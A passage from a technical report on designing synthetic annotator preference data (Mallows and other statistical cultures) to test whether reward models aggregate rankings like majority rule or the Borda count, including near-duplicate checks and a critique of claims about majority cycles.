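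The useful central rankings in step 3 differ by more than a swap of the top two items but by less than a full reversal. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) points out that mixing a ranking with a copy that swaps only the top two items gives much more correlated preferences than mixing it with its reverse. But with either mixture, Borda and majority rule give the same result in a large sample if the groups differ in size and share the same φ.

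Step 8 matters because a single draw can mislead. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, had juries of 30 simulated annotators choose among responses to moral questions, and drew each kind of jury 200 times. On a question about marriage, the most frequent Borda winner among present-day juries came first in 94% of draws, but the most frequent Copeland winner came first in only 51%. The margin of error on such a percentage is at most about 7 points with 200 draws, but can reach 22 points with 20.

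### One design with values

The example below tests whether a reward model follows the majority.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Target | The majority's first choice |
| Responses per prompt | 6, labelled A to F |
| Annotators | 1,000, in two groups of fixed size |
| Larger group's central ranking | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Smaller group's central ranking | B, C, D, E, F, A (5 of 15 pairs reversed) |
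| Larger group's share | 60%, 75% and 90% |
| norm-φ, the same in both groups | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 |
| Pairs | All 15, equally often |
| Labels per pair | 1,000, then 1 chosen at random |
| Free-score fits | 200 new profiles for each setting |
| Neural fits | 50 runs for each setting, with 500 training prompts and 100 new ones |
| Extra check | Near-copies of one response |

The three group sizes and three levels of norm-φ give nine settings. The next table shows which response should come first in each, with the majority's choice before the Borda winner:

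| norm-φ | φ | 60% share | 75% share | 90% share | Majority switches to A at | Borda switches to A at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.255 | B, B | A, B | A, A | 63% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 0.454 | B, B | A, B | A, A | 71% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 0.717 | B, B | B, B | A, A | 77% | 84% |

Only two of the nine settings distinguish the rules, because in the other seven a model that follows Borda also matches the majority.

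For a better measurement, based on the last two columns, the experimenter can raise the larger group's share in small steps and record where the model starts to rank A first. A model that follows Borda switches at about 84% whatever the noise, while one that follows the majority switches at a higher share as the noise rises. A model that switched at 80% would match neither rule at any of the three noise levels, and the experimenter could look for the cause in its text features or training.

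The number of annotators also affects what the test can show. At norm-φ 0.4 and a 75% share, 52.7% of the population prefer A to B, and a sample of 1,000 has a majority for A about 98% of the time. At norm-φ 0.7, the population narrowly prefers B, but A still has the majority in nearly a third of samples. Step 7 therefore requires exact results on every sample.

The Python package prefsampling can generate these profiles. According to its *Quick Start*, the `norm_mallows` function takes norm-φ directly, and a seed makes a run repeatable. The `concatenation` function suits this design better than `mixture` because it fixes the group sizes. `mixture` assigns each annotator to a group at random, which would lower the 98% to about 95%.

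Unless the user supplies a central ranking, `norm_mallows` always uses the order 0, 1, 2 and so on, which could ruin the test without any error message. The documentation's example mixes three Mallows models with different noise levels but keeps this default, so all three groups share one central ranking. Borda and majority rule would agree on any large sample from such a population. The pref_voting package, which Freedman used to compute the voting rules, also generates Mallows profiles with normalized dispersion.

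### Attaching rankings to text

The hardest step is moving from free scores to a neural model. The letters A to F have no meaning, but a reward model takes text as input. If it trains on only six texts, it can memorize a score for each, which repeats the free-score fit with more compute. To learn anything about the network, the experimenter needs many prompts and a link between a response's content and how annotators rank it.

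| Method | What the experimenter controls | What a network can carry over to new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary assignment | The exact distribution of rankings | Nothing |
| Scores built from text features | The features, each group's taste and the noise | How the groups value those features |
| Simulated persons | The description of each person | Anything in the text that affects the simulator's choices |

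Arbitrary assignment takes six real responses to each prompt and shuffles the letters among them. The experimenter keeps full control of the rankings, but no network can do better than chance on new prompts, because the text contains no information about the order. On the training prompts, the method can still show whether a network with shared parameters can store the order that free scores would give, and how much unrelated prompts interfere with one another.

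Scores based on features of the responses give the network a pattern to learn. Freedman gave each response a value from −2 to 2 on six moral dimensions: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each simulated annotator had a weight for each dimension, drawn from a mixture of two groups, and ranked responses by the weighted sum. Freedman fitted separate weights for each annotator and did not train a pooled reward model, but the same method could generate labels for one.

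Two features are enough for the design above. The amount of detail falls from A to F, and only A gives a direct recommendation. Both groups want detail. The larger group doesn't mind a direct recommendation, but the smaller group ranks any direct recommendation last. Sorting A to F by these preferences gives exactly the two central rankings in the table, and the experimenter can then add Mallows noise to each.

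A weighted sum of the two features can put either A or B first, so the network can express the majority's order. If it chooses B, the cause is how it aggregates the labels. The experimenter also has to rule out shortcuts. If detailed answers are always longer, the network may learn to favor length instead of detail, so some of the new prompts should come with long answers that contain little detail.

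Comparing the first two methods would also test the earlier prediction that similar prompts restore the Borda order even with one label per pair. The rankings have the same distribution under both methods, but the network can pool labels across prompts only when the prompts share features.

Simulated persons come closest to real feedback. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, asked GPT-4o mini for descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model then played three types of visitor and chose between pairs of descriptions:

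| Share of visitors | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

A small neural network learned from 1,000 such choices, taking each description as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Every choice used new descriptions, so the network could succeed only by recognizing the topics.

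If the visitors always follow their stated interests, 70% prefer romance to art, 70% prefer art to food, and 60% prefer food to romance, so the study's population contains a majority cycle. Against the other two topics, romance has 1.1 expected wins, art has 1.0 and food has 0.9, so the Borda count ranks romance first. These figures are this report's own calculations from the published shares. The trained network also gave romance the highest average reward over 20 runs.

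A drawback of simulated persons is that the experimenter doesn't set the noise directly. A language model may fail to follow its assigned tastes, or tend to pick whichever answer comes first. Before training, the experimenter should have each simulated person judge every pair in both orders, then measure how often the judgments match the assigned ranking. It makes sense to use simulated persons last, after the simpler methods have shown what the network does with known rankings.

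### Near-duplicates as an extra check

A test should include reworded copies of a response, because they can change the Borda winner. In the design above, every rule puts A first at the 90% share and norm-φ 0.2. Adding five near-copies of F, the response that both groups rank low, puts B ahead on expected wins, 8.89 to 8.81, although A still beats every other response by majority vote. B gains more because it beats F slightly more often than A does, and each copy adds that small advantage again.

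The experimenter should sample each annotator's ranking first and then insert the copies next to F. Adding them to the central rankings beforehand would create a different Mallows model, in which annotators scatter the copies and treat them as separate responses.

The Paris study ran a check of this kind with a neural network by adding a fourth topic, "restaurants", which is nearly the same as food. The expected wins become 1.7 for art, 1.5 for romance and 1.4 each for food and restaurants, so the Borda winner changes from romance to art. The network's highest reward also moved from romance to art. This result comes from one prompt with unusually distinct topics.

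Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model is not robust to near-copies. Their weighted remedy represents responses as points in a space. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, and the method multiplies each pair's loss by the weights of both responses. Adding a near-copy therefore mostly reduces the original's weight and hardly changes the others'. In the Paris study, adding the fourth topic barely changed the weighted rewards in either of the spaces they tried.

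### Other ways to generate annotators

A result that appears only in Mallows data may be due more to the Mallows model than to the reward models being tested. The reversal on Atari data in the study by Lanctot and colleagues illustrates this. Data from other statistical cultures (models for generating synthetic votes) can be used for comparison. Boehmer and colleagues surveyed 163 papers with election experiments from three artificial intelligence conferences up to 2023. The percentages below refer to the 130 papers that used ranked ballots.

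| Statistical culture | Papers | How it generates rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 54.6% | Every ranking is equally likely |
| Mallows | 28.5% | Rankings spread around a central one |
| Euclidean | 20% | Annotators and responses are points in a space, and nearer responses rank higher |
| Urn | 15.3% | Later annotators often copy earlier ones |
| Single-peaked | 9.2% | Responses lie on a line, and each annotator's liking falls on either side of a favourite |

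Impartial culture is highly unrealistic. Boehmer and colleagues found it "a bit worrisome" that 16.2% of the papers used only this model, and they recommend it only for comparison with earlier work. It tests a reward model on pure noise, because the population splits evenly on every pair and any order in the fitted scores is due to chance.

The urn model starts with one copy of every possible ranking. Each annotator draws a ranking, then returns it with extra copies. The number of extra copies is a parameter α times the number of possible rankings. With six responses and α = 0.2, the second annotator has the same ranking as the first about 17% of the time, compared with 33% at α = 0.5. This produces blocs of annotators who agree completely, and the blocs' sizes and rankings vary from run to run. Adding annotators does not bring the profile closer to a population known in advance, so the experimenter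 has to calculate the voting results separately for each run.

In Euclidean data, tastes vary gradually instead of falling into separate groups. Such data are a useful contrast because a method that looks for groups will return some even when none exist.

Single-peaked data can make Borda disagree with the majority without any majority cycle. The earlier profile of five annotators (three with the ranking A, B, C and two with B, C, A) is single-peaked if the responses lie on a line in the order A, B, C. Boehmer and colleagues recommend using both common methods of sampling single-peaked rankings, because the resulting profiles differ noticeably. Conitzer's method picks each annotator's favourite uniformly at random, so with six responses, each is the favourite of about 17% of annotators. Walsh's method makes every single-peaked ranking equally likely, so the two middle responses are each the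 favourite of about 31% of annotators, and the two at the ends about 3% each.

For realistic profiles, Boehmer and colleagues suggest combining real data with normalized Mallows models, Euclidean models in several dimensions and urn models with a small α. Faliszewski and colleagues found that many profiles from Preflib, a public library of real preference data, were close to Euclidean profiles with 2 to 10 dimensions and urn profiles with α from 0.2 to 0.5. Some Preflib profiles lay in a region that none of the models reached.

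They also found no strongly polarized profiles in the library. A profile with two groups that hold firm, conflicting rankings is therefore more like a stress test than a typical election, though this may not be true for rankings of chatbot responses. A mixture fitted to real data would be a milder test. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* used one that Lu and Boutilier had fitted to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi.

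Boehmer and colleagues advise plotting the individual rankings before using them, whatever their source. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) calls such a plot a map of preferences. Each point is a ranking, and rankings that differ by few swaps lie close together. If two groups were mistakenly given the same central ranking, the map would show one cluster instead of two.

### How the generator can decide the conclusion

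*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* argues that reward models almost always fail to capture human preferences, because majority cycles are almost certain. A set of scores captures preferences, in this sense, if the majority's choice in every pair has the higher score. No scores can do that for a cycle. The paper's theorem about cycles, mentioned earlier, rests on these assumptions:

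- Each annotator has a complete ranking of n responses, without ties.
- There are at least three annotators, and they draw their rankings independently from the same distribution.
- That distribution is either impartial culture or a Plackett-Luce model whose weights all stay between two fixed positive limits. (The paper calls the second the Luce model and distinguishes it from Plackett-Luce, but the formula is the same.)

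The probability of at least one cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. These constants are the same for any number of annotators under impartial culture, but under Plackett-Luce they depend on that number and on the limits for the weights.

With enough annotators, majority cycles disappear when the rankings come from a single Mallows population or a Plackett-Luce population with unequal weights. For example, suppose annotators rank 300 responses according to a Mallows model with φ = 0.5, and the responses are divided into 100 sets of three neighbours in the central ranking. Three annotators produce a cycle within a given set 3.1% of the time, independently of the other sets, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 95%. With 247 annotators, the majorities match the entire central ranking at least 95% of the time, so the chance of any cycle is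 at most 5%.

| Population, 300 responses | Chance of a cycle, 3 annotators | Chance of a cycle, 247 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | At least 99% | At least 99% |
| One Mallows model, φ = 0.5 | At least 95% | At most 5% |

How often cycles appear in synthetic profiles depends on how many responses and annotators the researcher chooses, so it doesn't show how people judge chatbots. A researcher who adds responses while keeping three annotators will conclude that cycles are unavoidable, while one who adds annotators to the same Mallows population will conclude that they hardly exist.

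The generator also matters when the number of annotators is fixed. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the chance of a Condorcet winner with three annotators and n responses falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. It argues from this that Nash learning will usually produce a policy that mixes several responses instead of always giving the same one.

In a Mallows population with φ fixed at 0.5, each annotator ranks the best response first slightly more than half the time, however long the list. With three annotators, at least two therefore rank it first in more than half of all samples, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Nash learning without limits on training would then settle on that response.

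If the Plackett-Luce weights are bounded, every response's share of first places approaches zero as the list grows. The same happens in the Mallows model with a fixed norm-φ but not with a fixed φ, so fixing norm-φ would probably bring the Mallows result closer to the Plackett-Luce one. A reported rate of cycles or Condorcet winners is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the number of annotators, the number of responses and the parameter that the experimenter held fixed.
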